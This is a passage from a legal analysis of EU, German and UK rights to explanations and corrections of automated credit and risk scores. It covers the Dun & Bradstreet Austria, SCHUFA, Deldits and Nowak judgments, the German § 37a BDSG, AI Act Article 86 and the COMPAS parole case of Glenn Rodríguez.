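Neither experiment tested whether people could find a false entry about themselves, and none of the credit-report checks compared two ways of presenting the same file. These studies therefore don't directly support Wachter and colleagues' central claim that a short explanation makes wrong data easier to find, or Huang and Grote's claim that asking is better.

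A direct test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could plant one false and decisive entry in copies of volunteers' real files and refuse everybody an imaginary loan. One group would get the whole record, one a single counterfactual, one a complete list of counterfactuals and one a table of points. If two of these forms led 60% and 75% of people to the false entry, about 150 people per group, or 600 in all, would be enough to detect the difference with the usual 80% probability. The researchers should also ask those who found nothing whether they now believe that their file is correct, because people reassured by a true but irrelevant explanation may be worse off than people who got no explanation and kept their doubts.

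## Must the decision-maker say which data mattered?

Whichever form of disclosure helps people most, a refused borrower gets it only if someone is required to provide it. Wachter and colleagues believed in 2017 that the GDPR's binding text entitled her to an overview of how the system worked in general, but not to an explanation of the decision about her. A woman in Vienna tested that interpretation in a dispute over a phone contract.

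### Ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a contract with a woman identified as CK, which would have cost her €10 a month. It relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's creditworthiness and had found hers insufficient. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on the case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

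CK first went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her anything more. So far it had told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". On 23 October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the company told her nothing new. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused because it considered that the company had already done enough.

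She sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data from which the company formed each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company gave her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

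This is close to the table of points that SCHUFA now publishes. The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answer, so the company was to add a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers.

The Vienna court had good reason to want a way to check the information CK had received. That information, which included a score, showed her to be a very good credit risk, but the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court reasoned that the right of access is useless if a controller may give out incorrect information. In February 2022 it asked the Court of Justice how much a controller has to disclose and whether the person must be able to verify what is disclosed.

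### The Court's answer

In paragraph 57 the Court held that Article 15(1)(h), the part of the right of access that deals with automated decisions, gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and what result it produced for them. The holding applies only to decisions that fall under Article 22, so it does not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement.

Wachter and colleagues had set Recital 71 aside because the preamble is not binding, but the Court used the recital to interpret the binding article. It did not discuss their argument about which paragraphs of Article 22 the duty to inform people mentions. It reasoned instead that people need the information mainly to state their view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons.

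The controller must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" matters here because the company seems to have described one calculation and used another. The Court added that if the two calculations gave different results, the company had to explain the difference, and that CK was entitled to see the credit profile sent to the operator. The right of access thus extends to inferred data such as a score.

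In paragraph 59, the Court rejected two kinds of answer, the "mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. Under paragraph 61, the person must be able to understand which of her data the system used, however complex the system is. For profiling like that in CK's case, the Court said in paragraph 62 that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far "a variation in the personal data" used for the assessment would have changed the result.

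That is a counterfactual explanation, although it isn't called one. The Court neither adopted nor rejected the expert's list. A formula with five terms is hardly complex, so a lender with a simple scorecard could probably still send the table of points if it also explained the table.

### Which variation?

Suppose the loan applicant's lender relies on paragraph 62 and writes that an income of €35,500 would have led to approval. The statement is true and easy to understand, but it does not reveal the stranger's missed payment. Whether it would satisfy the Court depends on how one reads two neighbouring paragraphs.

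On a lenient reading of paragraph 62, one variation is a complete answer. The lender could then choose which variation to give, with the freedom that Goethals and colleagues and Hinns and colleagues measured. But paragraph 61 requires that the applicant can understand which data the system used, and the letter doesn't mention her payment record, address history, credit applications and debt, which the system also used. It seems more natural to read the two paragraphs together, so that the lender names all five inputs and then says how a variation would have affected the result.

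A stricter reading is also possible. The Court referred to a variation in the data that the system took into account, which could mean all of that data. The lender would then have to give the applicant the complete list of single-input counterfactuals, including the one for the missed payment. The Court did not choose between these readings, because it left the application to the Vienna court.

### Explaining the result and checking the data

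Paragraph 63 deals with a different question, namely whether the information must let a person verify that her data are correct. The Court's answer was that this belongs to the opening words of Article 15(1), which give her access to the data themselves. An explanation under Article 15(1)(h) serves the right to contest. A copy of the data serves the right to rectification. (Some North American and Korean laws tie explanation and correction more closely together.)

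In 2017, Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations partly because they thought the law left a gap. The Court has since closed that gap for decisions under Article 22. It also named the counterfactual as a form of explanation that a judge may accept.

The two paragraphs give less support to the claim that counterfactuals help people find wrong data. The Court accepted counterfactuals as a way to explain a result, but expected people to check accuracy by looking at the data. This is closer to the view of Huang and Grote, who would have the bank show Aisha its record. Paragraph 63 does not stop a person from using an explanation to look for errors, but a controller that sends a true counterfactual about a correct input does nothing wrong merely because the error is elsewhere.

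On its own, paragraph 63 also brings back the burden that worried Wachter and colleagues, since a copy of the data may run to thousands of items. Paragraph 61 removes most of that burden, because once the bank has told the applicant which items the system used, she can find them in her copy and check only those. The law therefore already entitles her to most of the reduction in checking that Wachter and colleagues expected from counterfactuals in their 2017 paper, whether or not the bank computes one.

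The exception is a system with thousands of inputs. A list of 5,000 inputs would satisfy paragraph 61 in substance but would hardly be concise, so the controller would have to select or group them. Counterfactuals are one sensible way to select them, and the 2017 argument remains strong here.

People whose cases a human reviewed can access their data under the opening words of Article 15(1), which apply to any processing, but the judgment gives them no right to learn which data mattered. They are in the position that Wachter and colleagues described in 2017. The proposal to give counterfactuals "unconditionally", even where a human took part, would still benefit them.

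### Who judges the trade secret?

Austrian law generally excluded access when it would compromise a business or trade secret of the controller or a third party. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. EU law requires the interests to be balanced case by case, so a member state cannot decide the result in advance.

A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must instead give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much of it the person may see. Under the preamble to the GDPR, the outcome should not be a refusal of all information. The authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy, which makes it easier for a company to hand over its formula.

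The expert's verification list would probably have to be handled the same way, since it consists of other people's scores. CK may never see it, so somebody else would have to check whether the company's explanation matches its model. An authority that holds the formula and the recorded inputs could do that by rerunning the calculation, the kind of check that Bordt and colleagues found outsiders could not make.

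An authority looking for a compromise may well choose counterfactuals as a form of partial disclosure, because they reveal much less than a schedule of points. People with wrong data would be better served if the authority first made sure they received the list of inputs, and only then considered how much of the weighting to protect. The recorded values are the applicant's own data, and the names of five inputs reveal very little to a competitor.

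The procedure is slow. In CK's case, which concerned a contract that would have cost €120 a year, more than five years passed between the final Austrian ruling and the judgment in Luxembourg.

### When the score is the decision

CK had a right to an explanation from the rating company, although it was the phone operator that had turned her down. The Court had laid the basis for this in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). In that case, a woman who had been refused by a lender asked SCHUFA for information about her data and demanded that it erase entries she considered incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual elements and their weights as a trade secret. She complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse and then sued the commissioner.

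SCHUFA argued that it only calculates a score and that its customers make the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the agency would owe people no explanation because it decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

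If a false entry reaches the bank only as part of a score, the bank's own counterfactual cannot reveal it. After the 2023 judgment, the agency must explain the score, and its explanation can cover the payment history.

The condition in the judgment lets companies avoid having to explain a score. If a bank gives the score only modest weight, the agency's calculation is not a decision, and the right to an explanation from the agency does not apply. SCHUFA welcomed the ruling and pointed out that it already advised its customers not to rely on the score alone.

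Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with that condition in October 2026, in a case described in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026). SCHUFA had sent a man a table of all the scores it had passed on about him in twelve months. For enquiries from the same bank, the stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, with no explanation of the difference. A court in Chemnitz rejected his demand to know how SCHUFA had calculated the scores, but the appeal court in Dresden partly granted it.

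The Federal Court set aside the Dresden rulings, and ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that four cases must be reheard there. Commentators disagree about who won. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, presents the outcome as a victory for the data collectors, because a person can demand details of the calculation only if a company based its decision decisively on the score. Pfitzer stresses that the court made this much easier to prove. A refusal soon after SCHUFA sent the score is enough, and the explanation must then be intelligible.

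Both describe the same compromise, and it suits a refused borrower fairly well. She knows the date of the refusal, and SCHUFA's own table gives her the date of the score. It doesn't help someone who wants to check a score before applying for a loan. The lawyer Beata Hubrig objects to the rulings in her commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026; "transparency only once it hurts"). SCHUFA is replacing its old model, but she warns against dismissing the rulings as outdated for that reason, because she thinks they set a dangerous course.

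### Germany's duty to disclose the weights

German lawmakers have since gone further than the Court of Justice. The new § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), came into force on 20 November 2026. It allows scoring as an exception to Article 22 and attaches conditions. Anyone who produces a score must, on request, tell the person in plain language:

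- which of her data and which criteria went into the score
- how the most influential criteria and categories of criteria are weighted against each other
- how much the particular score can tell anyone about her
- which scores the controller has produced and who received them

The first two items require the controller to name the inputs and say which kinds of input count most, so the answer to this section's question is yes. The controller must also keep the necessary information for a year. This is useful because an explanation from a later model can mislead, but a person who asks after the year ends may be too late.

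The provision still doesn't require the decision-maker to say which data were decisive. Suppose the loan applicant learns that payment history and income weigh most. She sees the missed payment among her data and knows that it matters, so she will probably find the error. But a general weighting doesn't tell her that the entry lowered her score by 40 points when she was 22 short. The text can also be read as requiring disclosure of the weights that mattered most for her own score, which would be more helpful. In *Faires und transparentes Bonitäts-Scoring gesetzlich verankern*, its comments on an earlier draft, the consumer federation vzbv asked for definitions of "criteria" and "categories", but the enacted text defines neither.

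Other paragraphs limit the data a score may use, which leaves less to check. A score may not use a person's age, sex or name, data from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, or address data. If "address data" includes how long somebody has lived in a place, the loan applicant's lender would have to drop one of its five inputs, and SCHUFA one of its twelve criteria. Credit agencies may count an unpaid debt only under certain conditions. One set of conditions includes two written reminders, a warning that the debt may be reported to a credit agency, and a debtor who has not disputed the debt.

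The scope of § 37a is less clear. Its wording lets anyone with a score ask, whether or not they were refused. But the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's independent data protection authorities, decided six days after the law came into force that it applies directly only to automated decisions under Article 22. According to its *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a national rule that went further would conflict with EU law. The decision says that controllers outside Article 22 should still take the lists of forbidden data and admissible debts into account when they justify their scoring, but it does not extend the duty to disclose weights in the same way.

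### Loans where a clerk was involved

The same German act carries out the EU's consumer credit directive, 2023/2225, and its loan rules do not use the word "solely". If a credit check merely includes automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask the lender for human intervention. She can then demand a clear explanation of the check, including the logic of the automated part and its significance for, and effects on, the decision. She can also state her view and have the lender review both the check and the decision. The lender must tell her about these rights even if she does not ask.

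She is therefore still entitled to an explanation when a clerk has genuinely reviewed the decision, which is an improvement on Article 22. The directive binds all member states, so these rights are not limited to Germany. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), member states had until 20 November 2025 to write it into national law, a deadline that Germany missed by about six months.

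The directive doesn't require the lender to rank the inputs by influence. A lender could explain the logic of its check without mentioning the borrower's missed payment, though it would be hard to explain the check's effect on the decision that way.

When a lender refuses an applicant because of information from a credit database, it must also tell her at once and give her the information it received, details of the database and the categories of data it considered, so that she knows which file to check. When a credit database records that a borrower is in arrears, its operator must notify her within 30 days. If a namesake's arrears were recorded against a customer who had never missed a payment, she would learn of the error before she applied for anything, provided that the notice went to her and not to the namesake.

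The act separately requires a lender to disclose that it used automated processing to personalise an offer. This helps a borrower who gets a loan but pays more because of a false entry, although the lender need not say in the notice which data raised the price.

The right to a human review and explanation covers only ordinary consumer loans, not mortgages. Aisha would learn that the bank's check was automated, but she could not use this right to have her debt-to-income ratio explained. She would have to rely on the GDPR, as would somebody refused an ordinary phone contract.

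### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 contains another right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if the decisions aren't fully automated. People have the right if such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". The high-risk uses include credit scoring and some assessments of the risk that a person will reoffend, so the article could help the prisoner whose file contains another man's conviction. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

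A decisive input should count as a main element of the decision, but the article doesn't mention inputs, and the Court of Justice has not settled the point.

The Act's high-risk obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed to postpone them, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection*. Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement on the AI amendments on 7 May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The Commission's proposal set December 2027 as the latest start for uses such as credit scoring and postponed the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on that classification. If a person invoked it in December 2026, the lender would probably reply that the right has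 not started yet.

The table applies these rules to the loan applicant, assuming that she lives in Germany and wants an ordinary consumer loan.

| Rule | Applies if a clerk genuinely reviewed the refusal? | Names the inputs? | Says which mattered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the data, GDPR Article 15(1) and (3) | Yes | No, they are somewhere in the copy | No |
| Explanation, GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | No | Yes | Yes, possibly through one variation that the lender picks |
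| Scoring, § 37a | No, according to the authorities | Yes | Yes, by general weight |
| Consumer credit explanation | Yes | Not expressly | Partly, as the effect of the automated check |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | Not expressly | Probably, as a main element |

She can use several of these rules together. If no clerk was involved, the best combination is probably § 37a for the inputs and Article 15(1)(h) to ask what the result would have been without the missed payment. No rule in the table plainly obliges the lender to answer the counterfactual question she chooses.

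### Pending changes in the EU

The Commission's proposal to amend the GDPR could change the law on which the judgment rests. According to EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations that opposes the change, it would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Court tied the explanation to the right to contest the decision, so its reasoning should hold as long as that right remains.

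According to the law firm Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, the Commission would also give controllers more room to refuse access requests or charge for them. Controllers can already refuse manifestly unfounded or excessive requests, and the proposal would add requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. Someone checking whether a missed payment is really hers is plainly protecting her data. A lender might still argue otherwise if she says she wants a copy of her data for a lawsuit about the loan.

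The member states' governments seem less keen. An early draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dates from 20 February. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the structure of Article 22. White reports that the position the governments agreed in October keeps the existing definition of personal data, which matters here because people have access only to what counts as personal data. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site behind GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, so the final wording is hard to predict.

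### The United Kingdom

Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that version's Article 22 with four new articles, which have applied since February 2026. Controllers may now take most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, and the stricter limits remain mainly for sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards include information about the decision and the chance to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

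"Information about the decision" could mean a list of influential inputs or little more than a notice that the decision was automated. The Act doesn't specify which, though it lets the government add detail by regulation. British courts may take the Vienna case into account when they interpret the right of access, but it does not bind them, because the Court of Justice ruled after Britain left the EU. A British lender can therefore still argue for the 2017 reading.

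## Does showing that an input mattered help to get it corrected?

Suppose the lender confirms in a letter that the loan applicant would have got her loan if her record had not shown a missed payment. She now knows that the entry decided the result, but the letter doesn't show that the entry is wrong. The namesake who really did miss the payment could apply with the same five inputs and receive an identical letter.

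A counterfactual can prove that an input influenced a decision, but not that the input is inaccurate, which is all that matters under Article 16.

Influence matters more for the other things she might want.

| What she wants | Must she show that the entry is wrong? | Must she show that it mattered? |
|---|---|---|
| Correction, Article 16 | Yes | No |
| A pause in its use while the lender checks, Article 18 | No, disputing it is enough | No |
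| A different decision, Article 22(3) | Yes, if the error is her only ground | Not formally, but her case is weak without it |
| Compensation, Article 82 | Yes, or she must show some other breach | Yes, if her loss comes from the refusal |

Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage that results from a breach of the regulation. Suppose a lender with a false entry in its data about a woman refuses her a loan, and she borrows €10,000 elsewhere at 9% instead of 6%. The refusal costs her about €300 in the first year. She can attribute that loss to the false entry only if the lender would have approved her without it, and a counterfactual explanation can provide evidence of that.

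Showing that an input mattered can also speed up its correction. A lender with many disputed entries will probably deal first with the one that led it to refuse a loan, and the applicant can use that information to decide whether to spend a weekend looking for old statements.

An input's influence on a decision bears on its accuracy in one respect, because the GDPR judges accuracy by the purpose of the processing. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion*, give the example of a sequenced genome with a few errors per million data points. If somebody uses the genome only to identify a person, the errors are insignificant and it would make no sense to call the data inaccurate. The paper suggests weighing the possible effects on the person against the controller's costs.

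The same reasoning could apply to a rounded income. Suppose a lender has recorded €30,000 for somebody who earns €30,400, which lowers her score by 1.6 points. If her score is 518, she has little to complain about. But if it is 539, she would have passed with her exact income, and the lender could hardly maintain that the rounded figure was accurate enough for deciding on loans. This reasoning helps only with small imprecisions, because a record of a missed payment that she in fact made is false whatever her score.

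### Question 19

Glenn Rodríguez proved that an input mattered without help from the people who held his data. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, described his case in Washington Monthly in 2017. Rodríguez was sixteen when police arrested him over an armed robbery of a car dealership in which an employee died, and a court convicted him of second-degree murder. Twenty-six years later he was taking college classes in a maximum-security prison, had trained service dogs for wounded veterans, and had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction.

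In July 2016 a parole board refused to release a prisoner, citing as one significant concern his high score for prison misconduct from COMPAS, a program that estimates risks from a questionnaire. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) report in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that COMPAS uses 137 variables, and warn that typing and data-entry errors are common when people fill in such forms by hand.

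New York's version contained two inputs about misconduct, the prisoner's official disciplinary record and a prison staff member's answer to question 19, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" Somebody had ticked "yes" for Rodríguez.

He knew his own record, so he needed no explanation to recognise the mistake. But he couldn't tell whether it affected his score, because Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS, treats the weights as a trade secret. So he asked other prisoners to show him their forms. One man's answers were the same as his except for question 19. Then the prison reassessed another man who also had a "yes" to that question. It changed that one answer to "no", and the man's score fell from 8 to 1 out of 10.

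That second comparison is a single-input counterfactual for somebody else. It applies to Rodríguez only if the answer has a similar effect on his score, which can't be assumed when the model is secret. Even if the model simply adds points, the effect on the final scale could differ. Rudin and colleagues describe how Northpointe calculates a raw score for the risk of reoffending and then converts it to a number from 1 to 10 by comparison with a local population. If the misconduct score works the same way, an equal number of raw points can change two men's final scores by different amounts. The man whose form otherwise matched Rodríguez's is therefore important evidence, and the two comparisons together make a strong case.

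They make it only for the score, though. A panel of people made the decision, and nobody can rerun the hearing with one answer changed. In January 2017 Rodríguez went back before the board with the same high score, told the commissioners that it did not represent who he was, and got parole, so a high score evidently did not rule out release. A low score might have got him out after the first hearing, about six months sooner, or it might have made no difference.

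According to Wexler, the comparison helped the prisoner persuade a rehabilitation coordinator, who wrote to him in September 2016 that the answer should be changed and that the original form must not go to the board again. Wexler explains that an error that might not affect the score could be a "red herring", not worth the staff's time to review. However, no new assessment followed. The prisoner wrote to lawyers and filed a formal grievance, but the prison never corrected the score.

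The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) gives a bleaker version, in which he could neither explain the effect of the error nor persuade anyone to correct it. In both accounts the score stayed the same, but they differ on whether he convinced the coordinator. In Wexler's more detailed version, he showed that the answer was wrong and that it mattered, and the prison accepted this in writing, but he had no way to make anyone act on it. Rudin and colleagues mention other documented cases in which people got COMPAS scores based on incorrect criminal histories and could not correct them after the decision.

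The GDPR is stronger here, at least on paper. A controller normally has one month to reply to a correction request, and the person can complain to the data protection authority about a refusal or silence. Rodríguez waited about four months between the coordinator's letter and his second hearing.

### Who has to prove the error?

Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, conclude from EU case law that the burden of proof falls on the person who requests a correction. This is so even though the GDPR requires the controller, such as a lender, to keep data accurate and be able to demonstrate that it does.

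In Häuselmann and Custers' reading, someone seeking a correction must supply objectively verifiable evidence that her version is right. They draw this standard from the rulings of several courts. The European Court of Human Rights applied it to a man's recorded ethnicity in Moldova, Dutch judges asked for something similar in a dispute about the date a school had deregistered someone, and Germany's highest administrative court compared a date of birth in a passport with "objective reality". Häuselmann and Custers point out that all these cases concerned data whose accuracy could be settled by evidence.

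The Court of Justice has since addressed the question directly. VP, an Iranian national, received refugee status in Hungary in 2014 because of his transgender identity, supported by certificates from specialists in psychiatry and gynaecology. The Hungarian authorities nevertheless registered him as female. When he asked for a correction in 2022, they refused because he had not proved that he had undergone surgery.

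In *Deldits* (13 March 2025), the Court held that a person may have to provide "relevant and sufficient evidence" of the inaccuracy, but only what the authority can reasonably require. The authority could not require proof of surgery, because that demand violated the rights to physical integrity and private life. Such proof was also unnecessary, according to the Court's press release *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), since a medical certificate could be enough.

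The Court added that if the register exists to identify people, the entry should apparently reflect the gender VP lives in, not the one assigned at birth. The person and the controller may thus have to agree on what a field is for before either can prove whether the entry is accurate. In a later Hungarian case described by EU Law Analysis (2026), the claimant relied on *Deldits* and argued that the register's field was called "sex", not "sex at birth".

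*Deldits* gives a way to judge a complaint reported by vzbv, in which SCHUFA wanted a man to provide a paid certificate of residence before it would correct the age of his address. The certificate is certainly relevant and sufficient, but it is less clear whether SCHUFA may reasonably insist on it. The GDPR makes requests for correction free of charge, but here the fee would presumably go to a public office and not to SCHUFA. A tenancy agreement and a few old bills would prove almost as much. If cheaper documents are enough, insisting on the certificate seems hard to justify, though a small fee is a far lighter burden than the surgery at issue in *Deldits*.

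He might not have needed the certificate if SCHUFA had told him where the entry came from, which Article 15 requires if SCHUFA knows the source. If a shop had passed on the wrong date, for example, he could have asked the shop to correct it. Another man wrote to SCHUFA in early April to ask for his data and a correction. He had received no reply by 3 May, around the end of the one-month deadline.

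The loan applicant has a harder task, because she has to prove that she never took out a loan, and she has no records of it to show. She can show that the date of birth on the entry is not hers, or ask who reported the debt and whose signature is on the contract. The company that reported the debt can answer those questions in minutes, while she may never be able to. Article 18 at least implies that the lender has to check the data, since it pauses the use of disputed data for as long as the controller needs to verify them.

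Sometimes neither side can prove whether the entry is accurate, for instance because the payment is old and both banks have deleted their records. On Häuselmann and Custers' reading, the entry would then stay, since the burden of proof is hers. She could ask to add her own statement under Article 16, but they note that it is unclear what the controller must do with it.

A counterfactual does not lighten this burden. It may make the lender more suspicious, because an applicant who knows that she would get the loan if one entry were different has a motive to claim that the entry is wrong.

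### Can an opinion be inaccurate?

A recorded address or payment is either right or wrong, but Question 19 asks how a man *appears* to a member of staff, and it isn't obvious that the answer can be wrong.

The leading case is about an exam. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the same open-book paper four times and then asked the accountants' institute for all the personal data it held about him. It sent 17 documents but not his marked script. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court of Justice held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, because personal data include opinions and assessments about a person. He could therefore assert the rights of access and rectification over them. (The case arose under the directive that preceded the GDPR, which had the same rule on accuracy.)

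However, Nowak could not use the right to correct his wrong answers. An exam is meant to measure what the candidate knows at the time, and his errors reveal that, so a script full of mistakes is accurate data. The Court said the data would be inaccurate if, for example, someone mixed up the scripts and attributed another candidate's answers to him, part of his script went missing, or the comments did not accurately record what the examiner thought.

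The first example fits the loan applicant and her namesake very well. The third matters for question 19, but it covers only a comment that misreports the examiner's view. It leaves open what happens when the view itself is unsound.

Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the duty of accuracy applies in full to opinions. They define an opinion as an assertion that somebody reaches by applying an interpretative framework to facts about a person, which produces new, probable facts. IAPP's *Why the accuracy principle should apply to opinions* bases the argument on the claim that both the facts and the framework can be more or less accurate. Nobody disputes this for the facts, but it is controversial for the framework, because a complaint that the standard was bad can easily become a complaint that one dislikes the judgement.

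Suppose the prison had been subject to these rules. The coordinator may have meant "no" but ticked "yes", which is the Court's third example and clearly inaccurate. Or the coordinator may have believed that Rodríguez had a recent infraction, perhaps after reading another man's file. The opinion would then be honest but based on a false fact, which Rodríguez could refute with his disciplinary record.

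The third possibility is that the coordinator knew about the clean decade and still thought the prisoner's earlier conduct was notable. No document refutes that, so the prisoner could challenge only the standard. He had some evidence for this challenge, because he had seen forms on which evaluators ticked "no" for men who had been violent within the past two years. If "notable" covers an infraction more than ten years old but not recent violence, the evaluators were not applying one standard, and their answers can't be accurate for comparing prisoners. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius would have grounds to call the "yes" on his form inaccurate. A more cautious court might say that he needed a procedure for reviewing the evaluation, like a candidate who thinks the examiner marked too harshly.

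Wexler reports that the answer should have been "no", and the coordinator's letter supports her, but neither shows which of the three mistakes was made. Whichever it was, the letter would probably have been enough for a correction, because by then the staff no longer held the opinion recorded on the form.

A European prison would mostly work under a separate EU directive on law enforcement, which requires authorities to distinguish facts from opinions in the data they store. Häuselmann and Custers consider this very difficult in practice. The last step of a COMPAS form removes the distinction by combining the official record and the evaluator's impression into one number.

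### What would it mean for a score to be wrong?

If we apply the definition to a formula, the applicant's score of 518 is also an opinion, with her five recorded inputs as the facts and the scorecard as the framework. The lender calculated correctly, so 518 is an accurate record of what the scorecard gives for those inputs, but it is not an accurate score for her because her true inputs give 558.

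Here a counterfactual comes as close as it can to proving inaccuracy. It can't show that the missed payment is false, but once she has proved that with documents, the calculation that showed the entry's influence also gives the correct score. If the right to rectification covers scores, she can demand that the lender replace 518 with 558, without relying on anyone else to work out how the corrected entry changes her score.

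Whether the right to rectification covers scores is disputed. In the SCHUFA case on automated decisions, the Advocate General, who advises the Court, mentioned rectification only where the data used to calculate the score were inaccurate. The Court was not asked about this and did not address it. The Article 29 Working Party, the regulators' joint body at the time, took the broader view that people can have both input and output data corrected. Häuselmann and Custers agree, because Article 16 refers to inaccurate personal data and makes no exception for data that a controller has derived.

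Correcting the inputs solves the problem only if the inputs are wrong. Suppose every entry in her file is true and the system predicts a 7% risk that she will fall behind. She is sure that she won't. If 1,000 people get this prediction and about 70 of them fall behind, it is a good prediction. She can't refute it even by repaying every instalment, since about 930 of the 1,000 will do the same. Häuselmann and Custers call this the verifiability problem. When she asks for a correction, there is nothing to compare the prediction with, so the controller can reject her request.

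They describe a related problem with systems that infer emotions from a face or a voice. In one test, eight commercial programs recognised between 48% and 62% of facial expressions correctly, so many of their labels must be wrong. But only the person herself knows what she felt, and her word is not objectively verifiable evidence. Usually no one disputes the label, because controllers often treat inferred data as trade secrets and people never learn that the data exist.

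### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt, two of the three people who proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, later suggested a different remedy for such data in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argue that inferences are "economy class" personal data, less protected than the facts a person supplies, although they may now pose the greatest risks to privacy. They observe that data must be verified before it can be corrected. A lender can check a guess at somebody's income by asking her, but nobody can check in this way that she is a "high-risk borrower". They read the Court's judgments as leaving such evaluations to other areas of law, so a person can contest one only where a procedure exists for doing so.

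Häuselmann and Custers think this reading of *Nowak* is wrong. They argue that the Court excluded only attempts to misuse the right to rectification, such as improving one's exam answers afterwards. The judgment partly supports them, since the Court expressly extends rectification to the examiner's comments, but every inaccuracy the Court mentions is clerical.

Under the proposal, a controller would have to justify certain inferences before using them widely. It would explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is acceptable and relevant for the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The duty would apply to inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and to hard-to-verify inferences that controllers use for important decisions. It would apply even when a decision is not fully automated. Wachter and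 Mittelstadt cite as a precedent an earlier German law on credit scoring that required scientifically sound methods and banned predictions based only on addresses.

Afterwards the person could contest an inference as inaccurate or unreasonable and offer further information. If the inference is that Jessie owns a home, and Jessie shows that this is false, the controller should correct it. If the inference is that Jade will default on a loan within five years, Jade can only try to persuade the controller. Wachter and Mittelstadt would leave the evaluation to the controller, so it may listen to Jade and still keep its prediction.

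Under the proposal, a person no longer has to prove that a prediction about her is false, which may be impossible. She can instead object that the data behind it are irrelevant or the method unreliable. A counterfactual is more useful for this kind of objection than for an ordinary correction. For example, if changing only her postcode would turn a refusal into an approval, the lender has to defend its use of postcodes.

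Häuselmann and Custers doubt that it would work. A controller can easily declare its methods accurate and reliable, and it has every reason to, since saying otherwise would mean admitting that it was breaking the law. It could then cite its own declaration whenever somebody asked for a correction. They also find terms such as "high-risk" and "important decisions" too vague. The first objection is serious if nobody checks the declarations, but weaker if a regulator can demand the statistics, because a failure rate, unlike a prediction about one person, can turn out to be false.

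Häuselmann and Custers also discuss a proposal by Ausloos, Veale and Mahieu to keep both versions on file when the controller has good reasons to disagree, and to require it to consider both. They object that the disputed data would remain in use. They propose instead to reverse the burden of proof for data that a system has inferred. Once a person contests such data, the controller would have to correct them as she asks or stop using them, unless it could show that its interest in using them prevails.

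That would help people with an accurate but unwelcome prediction just as much as people with a wrong one. Anyone with a low score could contest it, and lenders would have to defend thousands of sound predictions one by one. Häuselmann and Custers maintain elsewhere in the same article that a controller need not change an accurate score merely because the person dislikes it. But their test depends on whose interests prevail, so a controller could win with a wrong prediction or lose with a correct one.

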